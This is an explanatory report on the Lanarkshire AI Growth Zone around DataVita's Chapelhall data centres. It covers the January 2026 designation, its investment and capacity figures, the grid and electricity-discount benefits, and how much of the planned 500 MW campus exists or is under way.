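# The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone: DataVita's data centre site in North Lanarkshire

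## What was announced in January 2026, and by whom

The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone is a plan for a large campus of data centres around an existing data centre at Chapelhall, near Airdrie in North Lanarkshire, east of Glasgow. A Scottish company, DataVita, is developing it in partnership with CoreWeave, a US firm that rents out computing power for AI. On 29 January 2026 the UK government made the site an AI Growth Zone. The government gives this status to places where it wants large AI data centres, and the status brings help with power, planning and electricity costs. The zone is the first in Scotland and the fifth in the UK.

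Liz Kendall announced the zone as Technology Secretary, who heads the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Most of the figures circulated since then come from the UK Government's press release, *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities*; DSIT's written statement to MPs, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (UK Parliament, 2026); and a DataVita statement quoted at length in Scottish Financial Review's *DataVita AI Zone aims for £8bn investment, 3,400 jobs* (2026).

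| Figure | What it describes | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| £8.2 billion | Private investment | DataVita, repeated by ministers |
| More than 3,400 | Jobs "over the coming years" | DataVita, repeated by ministers |
| About 800 | The part of those jobs in AI work and in running the data centres | UK government |
| Up to £543 million | Community fund, over 15 years | DataVita and the UK government |
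| 500 MW | Data centre capacity | DataVita; DSIT told MPs "up to 500MW" |
| More than 1 GW (1,000 MW) | Wind, solar and battery capacity | DataVita |
| 9,000 acres | Size of the site | DSIT |
| £1.5 billion | CoreWeave's investment "with DataVita" | CoreWeave |
| £5 million | UK government money for the zone | Kirsty McNeill, a Scotland Office minister |

According to a note at the foot of the government's press release, DataVita supplied the investment and jobs totals "as part of their proposals to develop the site". They are therefore the developer's estimates rather than the government's. The release does not break down the £8.2 billion.

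The announcements also described the money differently. The press release called the £8.2 billion "committed", DSIT told MPs that the zone "will crowd in" the same sum, and the Scottish Financial Review article said DataVita was still "aiming to secure" it. The last version fits the evidence from that day best, because only CoreWeave announced a specific investment, of £1.5 billion. The press release doesn't make clear whether the £8.2 billion includes this investment. If it does, CoreWeave's share is about 18 per cent. The £1.5 billion was also part of £2.5 billion that CoreWeave had already pledged to AI projects across the UK.

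The description of the community fund also changed between the press release and the statement to MPs. The press release gives "up to £543 million", which the developer is to raise as data centre capacity comes online, so a smaller campus would mean a smaller fund. The statement omits "up to" and gives £540 million "committed over 15 years".

Data Centre Review's trade report *Lanarkshire becomes Scotland's first AI Growth Zone, UK's fifth* put the planned capacity at 100 MW. This conflicts with DataVita's and DSIT's statements and is probably an error. The site must meet agreed milestones to keep its designation.

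### The companies and the public bodies

DataVita has operated in Scotland for over a decade. It is the largest independent company building and running data centres there, according to the Scottish National Investment Bank, a public bank that has since committed £35 million to the project. Its customers include central government, local authorities and universities, which use DataVita to keep important systems on computers inside the UK. Its parent, the Scottish property company HFD Group, promised £1 million a year to local charities and community groups, in addition to the community fund.

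Before 2026, DataVita ran a single data centre at Chapelhall, DV1. Futurescot describes the company as the operator of Scotland's largest Tier III certified data centres, between Glasgow and Edinburgh. Tier III is an industry reliability grade for data centres where engineers can service any part of the power or cooling equipment without switching the computers off. The site therefore already had a fairly demanding business when the government designated it, though a much smaller one than the announced campus. A new building, DV3, is now under construction, and DataVita has since applied for permission to build another, DV4.

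CoreWeave buys large numbers of specialised chips, mostly from Nvidia, installs them in data centres and sells time on them to companies that train or run AI models. Computer Weekly's *Scotland gets AI growth zone boost in Lanarkshire* described the whole 500 MW as an "AI cloud" that CoreWeave is building, which goes further than any agreement CoreWeave and DataVita have made public. DataVita is developing the 500 MW, and CoreWeave's lease covers DV1 and DV3, which the Scottish National Investment Bank calls the first step in a larger planned campus.

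DSIT runs the AI Growth Zone programme and chose the site. The Scottish Government had no power to make the designation, but planning is devolved, so Scottish ministers set the policy for building there. They also helped with the bid. Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita's North Lanarkshire site named UK AI Growth Zone* reports that Richard Lochhead, then Scotland's business minister, said his government and its enterprise agencies had worked with prospective Scottish sites throughout the bidding. North Lanarkshire Council, the local authority, receives DataVita's planning applications, and the community fund is for its area. The council has publicly supported the project, most recently over the August financing (Eichler 2026, *North Lanarkshire Council welcomes £300m AI investment*).

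### What 500 megawatts means

A data centre is a building full of computers that people elsewhere use over a network. Samson (2026), in *Will Scotland benefit from the AI data centre boom?*, describes AI data centres as sprawling sites with vast banks of processors. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time, do most of the computing. Some train models by adjusting billions of internal numbers using large amounts of data. Others run finished models, for example to calculate a chatbot's replies. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the building also needs cooling equipment, which uses more power. Samson says Scotland attracts developers because it has plenty of wind power, a cold climate that makes cooling easier, and large areas of land away from the big cities.

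Developers give the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW) because the electricity supply limits how many chips can run at once. Floor area is a poor guide to how much computing the building can do, since each generation of chips packs more into the same cabinet. In *Data centres planned for Scotland could use three quarters of country's current* (2025), the campaign group Foxglove uses "capacity" to mean the maximum electricity demand of a site's computer equipment.

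A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which energy is delivered, much as speed measures how fast a car is moving. The amount of energy delivered over time, like the distance the car covers, is measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A campus drawing 500 MW for one hour uses 500 MWh. If it drew 500 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 4,380,000 MWh. Actual use would be lower, because data centres do not run at full power all year. The distinction matters more for generators. A wind farm with a capacity of 800 MW produces 800 MW only when the wind is strong enough, so the energy it delivers in a year is far below 800 × 8,760 MWh.

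Electricity demand in Scotland peaks on cold winter evenings, at 4,000 MW according to Foxglove. At full load, the finished campus would draw 500 MW, equal to one eighth of that peak.

That puts it among the "hyperscale" data centres, very large ones that developers usually build for one or a few cloud or AI companies. There is no agreed threshold. When Foxglove searched council planning websites in November 2025, it found eleven planned hyperscale sites in Scotland, seven of which had a stated capacity, ranging from 200 MW to 550 MW. The largest, at Ravenscraig, is also in North Lanarkshire. DataVita's campus is not among the eleven, but the search would have missed any scheme not yet in the planning system, so its absence is weak evidence of how far DataVita's plans had advanced. By the following summer, the law firm CMS was writing of 24 hyperscale projects at various stages (*Scotland's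 AI data centre ambitions face potential pause*, 2026).

DataVita said it would link its wind, solar and battery sites to the data centres by private wire, a direct cable from a generator to a customer that does not pass through the public grid. It said it would export the surplus to the grid and keep the cost of power below 10p per kilowatt-hour. A private wire is attractive because, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?*, new developments in the country wait eight to ten years for a grid connection. By July 2026, however, the government was telling the Guardian that the Lanarkshire site would connect to the grid.

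### The programme and the four earlier zones

AI Growth Zones come from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 commitments that the UK government published in January 2025. A year later, on the day of the Lanarkshire announcement, the government said it had met 38 of them. DSIT had published a policy paper on 13 November 2025 setting out how it would help zones deal with slow planning, high energy costs and long waits for power. Before ministers named a Scottish site, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that Scotland would get at least one zone in the new year, according to CMS's *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced*.

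Four zones came before Lanarkshire:

- Oxfordshire was the first. It is at Culham, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority does its research on nuclear fusion.
- The North East of England followed in September 2025, around existing campuses at Cobalt Park and Cambois. The government said it could attract up to £20 billion.
- North Wales is the zone that the government associates with small modular reactors, a type of compact nuclear power station planned for the area.
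- South Wales takes in several sites along the M4 motorway.

In January 2026 the government put the total for all five zones at up to 15,000 jobs and at least £28.2 billion of private investment. Lanarkshire accounts for £8.2 billion of that investment, or 29 per cent. Data Centre Review noted that the government has often built zones around several data centre operators, as in the North East, whereas Lanarkshire's is built around a single campus and its developer.

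According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), DSIT told researchers for Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, a report on which EuropeanPowell advised, that the North East zone's headline figure of £20 billion was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region had also received planning permission six months before the zone existed. This doesn't prove that DataVita arrived at £8.2 billion in the same way, and some of the Lanarkshire money has since materialised. But the North East case shows that an investment figure in an AI Growth Zone announcement can be a calculation of what a site could absorb, with no investors behind it yet.

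### Events from December 2025 to December 2026

The September planning application for DV4 appears to be the latest public step at the site. The October and November entries are about national policy and campaigning.

- **December 2025:** Foxglove publishes its count of planned hyperscale data centres in Scotland.
- **29 January 2026:** The UK government designates the Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone.
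- **3 May 2026:** Local campaigners are demanding more openness about plans for green belt land, according to OECD's *Campaigners Raise Concerns Over AI Data Centre Expansion on Scottish Green Belt* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports.
- **July 2026:** The Guardian reports that officials and developers privately acknowledged a problem with the site's power supply.
- **7 July 2026:** Stan (2026), in *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI*, reports that the Scottish National Party, which governs Scotland, has voted for a freeze on new data centres.
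- **15 July 2026:** Scottish ministers' officials publish a reply to a freedom of information request for the zone application, Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Growth Zone correspondence* (2026).
- **13 August 2026:** A second reply follows, on talks with DSIT about the choice of site: Scottish Government's *Discussions about the selection of North Lanarkshire as an AI Growth Zone* (2026).
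- **18 August 2026:** DataVita secures about £300 million of loans for DV1 and DV3, and Dell says it will move its Scottish team to the zone, as announced in UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*.
- **2 September 2026:** News of the DV4 application appears in Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall*.
- **27 October 2026:** Spotlight on Corruption publishes its report on who has had access to ministers over AI Growth Zones.
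- **28 October 2026:** The UK government is considering whether to make data centres invest in their local communities, reports Collins (2026), in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*.
- **8 November 2026:** The UK's growth minister says that data centre building will continue, according to Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*.
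- **24 November 2026:** A growing grassroots campaign against Scottish data centres is the subject of Holyrood's *Hyper-critical* (2026).
- **31 December 2026:** The year ends in which, as DataVita's managing director Danny Quinn said in August, the first facility is due for completion.

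## What AI Growth Zone status requires and gives

### How the government chose sites

The January 2026 designation followed a process that began almost a year earlier. The UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) invited councils, regional authorities and companies to submit expressions of interest from 10 to 28 February 2025. Sites had to be able to host at least 500 MW of AI infrastructure. Officials were especially interested in former industrial land and in places that already had a power connection of 100 MW or more, or a clear path to one. Think Digital Partners' *Government kickstarts next phase of AI Growth Zones* (2025) reports more than 200 responses. The government said this stage would inform its choice of sites but was separate from the formal selection.

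Formal applications opened on 30 April 2025. Applicants who wanted a decision that summer had to apply by the end of May. The process then stayed open with no closing date, and rejected applicants could reapply. Another UK government document titled *AI Growth Zones* (2025), updated in June, lists the criteria, four of which set a minimum.

| Subject | Minimum | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 500 MW by 2030 | Proof of a grid connection, or a documented on-site supply |
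| Water | Enough for 500 MW of AI infrastructure | Written confirmation from the water supplier |
| Land | 100 acres ready for building by 2028 | Title deeds or other proof of control, and a site map |
| Planning | Full consent by 2028 | Existing permission, or a dated plan for getting it |

Applicants also had to describe their delivery team and supply letters of support from the local authority. Sites gained from optional features such as good fibre connections, spare capacity on the local grid, forecast jobs and nearby land for low-carbon power. DataVita's planned wind and solar parks would have helped with the last of these. Applicants did not need to have raised any money or signed a tenant, and they could submit a plan with dates instead of planning permission, so a site could qualify well before anyone could build on it.

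Applicants could prove access to power in two ways. One was a letter confirming that the site had a secured connection agreement or formally allocated capacity. The letter could come from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system, from National Grid, or from the company operating the local transmission network. The other was a "credible behind-the-meter solution", meaning a supply on the customer's side of the meter, such as an on-site generator or a private wire. For this the government wanted technical documents such as feasibility studies, permit timelines and memorandums of understanding with suppliers. These are weaker evidence than a connection agreement, which is a contract for a stated capacity, because a memorandum of understanding is usually not binding. When it opened applications in April, the UK government had described the test even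 more loosely, as a 500 MW connection or "a clear plan" for getting one.

NESO (2025) disclosed in response to an information request in September 2025 that it had written only one letter in support of an AI Growth Zone bid. The letter went to Apatura, the developer of the rival scheme at Ravenscraig, and listed six connection agreements in Scotland with a combined capacity of 1,600 MW. Apatura held most of these agreements for battery storage and was still trying to change them to cover data centres as well.

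DataVita's absence from NESO's answer proves little. NESO pointed out that a developer with a connection agreement might not need a separate letter. DataVita could also have applied after September or relied on a private supply.

### The application that nobody outside can read

DataVita's application would show which proof of power it offered, but it is not public. The Scottish Government, which holds a copy, refused a request for it in May 2026, citing the exemption for commercial interests in Scotland's freedom of information law. Officials argued that the application contains confidential assumptions about a live project, and that publishing it would probably harm the companies while they were still negotiating over investment and infrastructure. They weighed this against the public interest in disclosure, as the law requires, and decided to withhold the document.

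The reply gave more detail about the Scottish Government's own role. Officials had written a due diligence document, which assesses a proposal's merits and risks, to support an AI Growth Zone bid. They released it with the passages on other proposed sites blacked out, so they had evidently considered sites besides Chapelhall.

They also listed three meetings with DataVita. The first was in December 2025, less than two months before the designation, for an "introductory discussion" of the proposal, with CoreWeave present. The other two, on 13 March and 15 May 2026, were informal updates with DataVita and North Lanarkshire Council, and the Scottish Government holds no formal agenda or minutes for either.

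This is slightly at odds with Richard Lochhead's claim of support throughout the bidding. Both can be true if Scotland's enterprise agencies did the earlier work, since the list covers only the Scottish Government's own meetings. But the list suggests that officials in Edinburgh got to know the companies behind this proposal late.

North Lanarkshire Council seems to have had little access to DSIT's leadership either. According to EuropeanPowell's account of the Spotlight on Corruption report, there is no record of any contact before designation between the council and DSIT's ministers, permanent secretary or directors general, apart from the formal application. The council may well have dealt with more junior officials, whom the record does not cover. It presumably also wrote a letter of support, since the criteria required one.

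### Priority for grid connections

*Delivering AI Growth Zones*, DSIT's policy paper of 13 November 2025, sets out the benefits of the status. DSIT called the wait for a grid connection the biggest single obstacle to the zones and estimated that its package could bring power to a site up to five years sooner. The government had been much less optimistic in June, when it warned applicants that its ability to speed up connections was "extremely limited" and that a site was unlikely to be viable if it relied mainly on ministers to bring its connection date forward considerably.

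A project that wants a large supply of electricity has to join a queue, and many of the projects in it may never be built. Ofgem (2026), the energy regulator, refers to around 73 GW of data centres in the queue. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) puts the AI data centre capacity that the country needs by 2030 at 6 GW, about a twelfth as much. DSIT proposed two ways of getting zones past the speculative projects:

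- **Reallocation** gives a zone priority when another project leaves the queue. If a developer elsewhere in central Scotland gave up a 200 MW connection, for example, the Lanarkshire campus could have a claim on that capacity ahead of projects that joined the queue earlier.
- **Reservation** holds capacity at a particular connection point for a strategically important project, so that nobody else can take it first.

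Parliament has since passed the necessary powers in the Planning and Infrastructure Act. In January, the energy minister Michael Shanks said in a written answer, *National Grid* (Shanks, 2026), that the government would use the Act to reserve and reallocate capacity for strategic projects, including AI Growth Zones.

Turning the powers into working rules has taken longer. The UK government consulted on changes to the connections process in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026). In July Ofgem published its own proposals for keeping unviable projects out of the queue, and took comments until 16 September. A&O Shearman's *Connecting data centres to the power grid* (2026) describes these as the first formal proposals on that part of the reforms. At the end of October, nearly a year after DSIT's paper, the Treasury still described reservation and reallocation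 as things the government would do.

The Connections Accelerator Service is a more modest benefit, though every data centre project in a zone qualifies for it. Its engineers can't add grid capacity, but they help a developer look for ways round a delay, such as using a different substation or connecting the site in stages. DSIT planned to start a pilot before the end of 2025.

DSIT also wants developers to be able to build their own high-voltage lines and substations where that would be quicker than waiting for the network company. Developers might then hand the equipment over or keep running it. In November 2025 the government was still exploring how this could work, and two months later Shanks spoke only of developing plans with Ofgem.

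### Why electricity would be cheapest in Scotland

The benefit with the clearest cash value is a discount on electricity. It depends on constraint costs, the payments made when the grid cannot carry power from generators to customers.

Suppose that on a windy night Scottish wind farms have sold 500 MWh more for the coming hour than Scotland can use and the lines to England can carry. NESO pays the wind farms to cut their output by that amount. Customers further south still need the electricity, so NESO also pays other power stations, often gas-fired ones, to generate more. Both payments end up on electricity bills. A 500 MW data centre in Lanarkshire would use the surplus on the Scottish side of the bottleneck, so NESO would not need to make either payment. The same data centre near London would leave the Scottish surplus unused and need another 500 MWh from southern power stations.

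A Scottish data centre saves nothing in this way on a calm day, because there is no surplus to absorb, so the saving per MWh is an average over windy and calm hours. DSIT set the maximum discount at £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. According to Scottish Construction Now's *Scotland’s AI data centres to get cheaper electricity under UK plans*, DSIT singled out Scotland because so much of its renewable power has to be turned down and because large grid connections are available there. Shanks (2026), in *Renewable Energy*, gave the similar reason that the discount would draw data centres towards surplus renewable power and reduce the use of gas.

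These rates are caps. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) explains that the discount is supposed to match the saving in constraint costs, up to the cap for each area, and that the caps are for a hypothetical 500 MW data centre. DSIT gave no figures for smaller sites, which matters in Lanarkshire because DataVita is building the campus in stages.

The discount is also confined to AI Growth Zones. Scottish Construction Now named Ravenscraig as a project that might benefit, but the government then chose Chapelhall as its only Scottish zone. A data centre at Ravenscraig, in the same council area, would relieve much the same bottleneck but get no discount under the scheme as DSIT described it. If the discount scheme goes ahead, it will give DataVita an advantage over its nearest large competitor.

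### What the discount could be worth

At full load all year, the campus would use 4.38 million MWh, so a discount of £24 per MWh would save about £105 million. DSIT's estimate for a 500 MW data centre is lower, at up to £80 million. DSIT did not publish its working, but assuming an average load of 76 per cent would explain the difference.

Power from a private wire would probably reduce the discount further, because DSIT intends to exempt data centres from part of what they pay into the electricity system, and many of those charges already don't apply to power that never passes through the public grid. The table applies the full £24 to three cases.

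| How the 500 MW campus runs | Electricity from the grid each year | Yearly discount |
|---|---|---|
| Full load, all power from the grid | 4.38 million MWh | £105 million |
| 76 per cent load, all power from the grid | 3.33 million MWh | £80 million |
| 76 per cent load, half the power by private wire | 1.66 million MWh | £40 million |

The government may never pay the largest of these sums, because it plans to review the scheme in 2030. When the government announced the zone, Particle.news' *Lanarkshire Named UK's Fifth AI Growth Zone With Billions in Private Investment* reported that the developers intended to reach more than 500 MW over four years. Even on that timetable, the campus would reach full size around the time of the review, and until then it would earn the discount on much less electricity.

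For a customer the size of DataVita's campus, £24 per MWh, or 2.4p per kilowatt-hour, is still a large reduction. DataVita has said it will keep the cost of power below 10p per kilowatt-hour. The Scottish Greens' *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres* (2026) compares the £80 million with an estimated annual bill of around £900 million for a 500 MW data centre, which would make the discount about 9 per cent. But even at full load, a £900 million bill means a price of more than 20p per kilowatt-hour, over twice DataVita's ceiling. At 10p, the discount would be nearly a quarter of the price.

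### Whether it is law, and who pays

As of early December 2026, the discount was still a proposal. DSIT had planned to settle the details after a consultation and start payments in April 2027, "subject to legislative timetables". In January 2026 Shanks called it the "proposed" AI Growth Zone Energy Support Scheme, and the Scottish Greens still described it as a government plan when they attacked it on 6 December. By then, less than four months before payments were due to start, ministers appear to have published neither a consultation on the discount nor legislation for it.

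DSIT says that other customers will pay nothing extra, because the discount returns what the data centre saves the system by lowering constraint costs. If the data centre saves £24 for every MWh it uses and gets a discount of £24 per MWh, other customers' bills stay the same.

This only works if DSIT estimates the saving correctly. If constraint costs fall by less than the discount, other customers will have to make up the charges the data centre is exempt from. The estimate could easily go out of date, because wind output varies from year to year and new transmission lines would ease the bottleneck with or without a data centre. The planned review would let the government correct it.

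The effect on bills also depends on whether DataVita, which was already at Chapelhall, would have expanded there without the discount. If it would have built the new data centres anyway, the discount deprives households and businesses of a reduction in their bills from lower constraint costs. DSIT's promise of no additional cost would still hold, because their bills would not rise.

The Scottish Greens object to any discount for data centres at a time when household energy bills are due to rise by 26 per cent in January. They calculate that the hyperscale data centres proposed for Scotland would have added £317 to household bills if all of them had already been running. This figure covers every proposed site, most of them outside any AI Growth Zone, so it cannot be used to estimate what a discount for Lanarkshire would cost. Treasury policy since October is that data centres should cover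 "any energy costs they create". The discount is consistent with that policy as long as it does not exceed the saving.

### Planning help and money for the area

Most of DSIT's planning measures do not apply at Chapelhall, because planning is devolved. For England, DSIT promised to change national policy to give significant weight to AI Growth Zones, and to use existing powers to protect their land from conflicting development. It also wanted early notice of relevant applications, so that ministers could take decisions away from councils where they thought it necessary. For the largest projects, it was considering whether decisions could take 12 months instead of 18. UK Parliament's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), the summary ministers gave the House of Lords, describes these as "planning reforms in England". For Scotland, DSIT committed only to working with the devolved administration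 to reduce planning barriers.

One measure that might apply in Scotland is a team of planning experts, for which DSIT set aside £4.5 million. The team would advise councils on AI data centres and give them grants. DSIT didn't limit it to England, but didn't confirm that Scottish councils could use it.

The largest public benefit for host councils also applies only in England. From April 2027, councils in England's AI Growth Zones are due to keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, for 25 years. DSIT expected this to bring in around £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. North Lanarkshire Council has no equivalent under the scheme.

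The arrangement has critics in England too. EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026) reports that the Sovereign AI Leadership taskforce has urged ministers to let councils keep more of this money. It also reports that Donald Campbell of Foxglove warns that national services could bear the cost.

Lanarkshire qualifies for the £5 million that Kirsty McNeill mentioned in January. DSIT offered every zone "up to an initial £5 million" for schemes designed with the local area. The money is meant to encourage local organisations to use AI, support AI-related research and help local start-ups grow. It is not for building the data centres, and it equals about 0.06 per cent of the £8.2 billion that DataVita wants to see invested.

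Each zone also gets an account manager and a taskforce. Part of the taskforce is supposed to look after local benefits, while the rest brings the developer, utility companies and officials together to deal with delays. DSIT said the National Wealth Fund would be willing to consider projects in the zones, and the fund has since guaranteed part of the lending to DataVita.

### Conditions on the status, and who enforces them

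A site can lose the designation. Particle.news described Lanarkshire's formal status as contingent on planning approvals and delivery milestones. The milestones do not appear in DSIT's policy paper or in the UK Government's August 2026 press release on DataVita's loans. In that release, the government described the site as "on track" to be among the first zones with advanced chips installed, but gave no date.

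The agreed milestones are not public. The closest public guide is the application criteria, which point to full planning consent and buildable land by 2028, and 500 MW of power by 2030. The milestones may well follow similar dates. DataVita's application, which the Scottish Government withheld, would have included a planning timetable unless the company already had permission for the whole site.

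Since October 2026 a zone has also had to reckon with the Treasury's Data Centre Covenant. This is a set of five tests that the government encourages every data centre to meet, and that "strategic" ones must meet to qualify for additional help:

- A data centre should pay for any energy costs it creates and make credible commitments for the grid capacity it requests.
- The developer of a strategic site should agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, with substantial investment linked to the size of the development.
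- New buildings should have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or better. This means that cooling and other overheads add no more than 30 per cent to the energy the computers use.
- Developers should create lasting local jobs, pay for apprenticeships and give priority to UK suppliers.
- The NHS and other public services should have secure and reliable access to computing power.

In return, the government offers strategic sites reserved and reallocated grid capacity, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). It would also help these sites take over connection contracts dated before 2030 from other data centre projects. In exceptional cases, a site could use temporary generators until its grid connection was ready. Bot Mutiny found no penalty for failing a test other than losing this help.

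The Treasury has not yet defined "strategic". Its promise to continue with all five AI Growth Zones leaves open whether a zone automatically counts as strategic. If zones don't automatically count, DataVita could keep its zone status and still have to qualify separately for the grid priority that DSIT attached to that status in 2025.

Responsibility for the programme has moved since the designation. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026 and brought AI policy closer to his own office. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* describes a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, led by Lord Vallance, who reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, AI minister under Starmer, is still responsible for the zones, now as part of a joint ministerial portfolio. Under the Covenant, the AI minister will chair a Ministerial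 Control Centre, supported by ministers from the Treasury and the energy department.

The AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit handles the day-to-day work. DSIT set it up to make sure each site is finished on time and to the agreed scope. When Dods wrote, after the August financing, the government had not confirmed which department the unit now belonged to.

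## The data centres and their tenant

DataVita's three Chapelhall projects, DV1, DV3 and DV4, are at very different stages. DV2 is a 1 MW facility outside the zone, in the basement of a Glasgow office building.

| Building | Stated capacity | Status in early December 2026 | Expected completion | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DV1 | 24 MW, growing to 40 MW | Operating, with an expansion under way | Expansion probably due by the end of 2026 | CoreWeave |
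| DV3 | Not published | Under construction | No separate date | CoreWeave |
| DV4 | 120 MW, according to a trade report | Waiting for a planning decision | 2029 at the earliest | None announced |

### DV1, the working data centre

HFD Group built DV1 on York Road, and it opened in 2016 with DataVita as its first occupier. DataVita bought the building from a group of private investors in 2021, according to BeBeez's *DataVita files to expand data center campus in Glasgow, Scotland* (2025), reprinted from the trade site Data Centre Dynamics.

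The building has four data halls with room for 2,000 racks, the cabinets that hold the computers, according to *DV1 Chapelhall*, a project page by the construction consultancy Gardiner & Theobald. Spread evenly across them, 24 MW is 12 kW per rack. Racks of AI chips need much more. Data Centre Solutions' *DataVita launches new service in response to exponential AI demand* reports that DV1 can now cool racks of up to 100 kW with air and up to 400 kW with liquid. At 100 kW each, the extra 16 MW that DataVita is adding would supply only 160 racks.

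That is probably why DataVita can increase DV1's capacity by two thirds without adding many more computer halls. In January 2025 it applied to put up an external plant building, the kind that houses power and cooling equipment. By December 2025 it had conditional permission to expand DV1 to 40 MW, according to New Project Media's *DataVita receives approval from North Lanarkshire Council for DV3 data centre plans*.

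Most sources give the building's capacity before expansion as 24 MW. An entry in an industry directory, datacenterHawk's *DataVita · DV1*, gives only 13 MW. But its floor area is also about an eighth of Gardiner & Theobald's figure, so the entry may cover only part of the building.

### DV3 and DV4

DV3 is under construction on 4.4 acres of cleared industrial land beside DV1. North Lanarkshire Council approved the three-storey building on 8 January 2026, three weeks before the government designated the zone. DataVita didn't give a capacity in its application and doesn't appear to have published one since.

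DV4 would be much bigger. DataVita puts the construction cost at £849.6 million over two years. Data Centre Review's *DataVita submits £850m DV4 plans in Scotland’s first AI Growth Zone* says the company is "reportedly" aiming for 120 MW. *DataVita seeks approval for third Chapelhall data centre* (Salivio, 2026) says that after public consultation, DataVita lowered the maximum height from 30 metres to 26 and moved the outdoor equipment to the south side, away from nearby homes.

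The application is for planning permission in principle, so DataVita would still need approval for the details before building. Data Centre Review said DV4 could be running by 2029 if the council decided around the turn of the year and construction began soon afterwards.

### Whether the first facility was finished in 2026

Danny Quinn said on 18 August 2026 that work was "well advanced on site" and that "the first facility completes this year" (National Wealth Fund, *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout*, 2026). He didn't name the facility, but it was probably the DV1 expansion, which got planning permission before DV3. DataVita had also already started building there for CoreWeave, using a separate £25 million loan described in UKTN's *Scottish data centre group expands AI capacity with £25m boost* (2026).

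Neither the two companies nor the UK government appear to have announced by early December that a facility was finished or that chips had been installed. CoreWeave had said in September 2025 that it would put Nvidia's Grace Blackwell Ultra chips into DataVita's data centres. Companies and ministers usually publicise such milestones, so the expansion was probably still unfinished, or at least not yet in use. DataVita had a few weeks left to meet Quinn's date.

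A finished building would not mean working AI computers straight away. CoreWeave would still have to install its racks, connect them and test them.

### How much of the 500 MW exists

Before its expansion, DV1 had 24 MW, about 5 per cent of the 500 MW target. The stated capacities of DV4 and the expanded DV1 total 160 MW, or 32 per cent. Even if DV3 were as large as DV4, the three buildings would total only 280 MW.

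DV3 is probably much smaller than that. DV4's construction budget is about £7 million per MW. At that price, the £300 million of loans for the DV1 expansion and DV3 would pay for about 42 MW. DV1 is getting 16 MW of that, which leaves 26 MW for DV3. This is a very rough estimate, and DV3 would be larger if DataVita were also putting in its own money. On these figures, the whole campus would reach about 186 MW, including a building that doesn't yet have permission.

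| Stage | Capacity | Share of 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Operating before the expansion | 24 MW | 5 per cent |
| DV1 expansion, under way | 16 MW | 3 per cent |
| DV3, under construction | Not published; roughly 26 MW by the estimate above | 5 per cent |
| DV4, applied for | 120 MW | 24 per cent |
| No building application yet | Roughly 314 MW | 63 per cent |

Quinn's remark in August that "every megawatt is contracted" therefore applies to DV1 and DV3, the two buildings the loans are for, and not to the 500 MW campus.

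The capacity target was unclear from the start, because DataVita and the zone's own website gave different figures on the day of the designation, according to a Data Centre Dynamics article reprinted in BeBeez's *New AI Growth Zone in North Lanarkshire, Scotland, could unlock 500MW* (2026). DataVita promised 500 MW of hyperscale capacity. The website listed 250 MW of hyperscale capacity, 100 MW for business customers and 40 MW for research and innovation bodies, a total of 390 MW.

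If the 390 MW on the website covers only the computers, cooling and other overheads would explain only part of the difference from 500 MW. DataVita says overheads will add 15 per cent, which would bring the total to about 449 MW. The website may also have described an earlier version of the plan, or only its first stages. Data Centre Dynamics asked DataVita about the difference but published its article without an answer.

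The breakdown would have set aside more than a third of the listed capacity for users other than a hyperscale tenant. So far, DataVita has not announced a building for research bodies.

DataVita hasn't set a date for the 500 MW of data centres. The government's launch announcement mentioned "more than 500MW" within four years, but this referred to on-site power generation. DataVita has also announced an ambition of 1 GW across central Scotland within five years, according to Digitalisation World's *DataVita achieves ‘gold standard’ OCP status*.

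### CoreWeave's business

CoreWeave is based in Livingston, New Jersey, and is listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. People in the industry call it a "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in AI computing, whereas Amazon and Microsoft offer a much broader range of cloud services.

CoreWeave often rents its buildings. It opened its first UK data centre in Crawley in October 2024 with Digital Realty, a data centre landlord, according to Intelligent Data Centres. A second followed in London's Docklands. At Chapelhall, DataVita will likewise provide the building, electricity supply and cooling for CoreWeave's chips.

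A CoreWeave data centre in Chester, Virginia, gives an idea of the scale and cost. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *CoreWeave Chester VA* (2026) that the site has 82 MW of power for computers and the computing capacity of 88,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip often used as a yardstick. It puts the capital cost at $3.1 billion, or about $38 million per MW. That is several times DV4's construction cost per MW, mainly because it includes the chips.

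CoreWeave's £1.5 billion (about $2 billion) would pay for roughly 53 MW at Chester's cost per MW, not far from the 42 MW estimated above for the DV1 expansion and DV3. The comparison is loose because the newer chips planned for Scotland have different prices and power needs, but both calculations suggest that CoreWeave's deal covers tens of megawatts rather than hundreds.

### Who will be able to use the computers

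CoreWeave has leased the full capacity of DV1 and DV3 for 15 years. It will decide who uses the computers and what they pay, within the terms of a lease that the companies haven't published. Either a university in Glasgow or a company in California could rent time on them.

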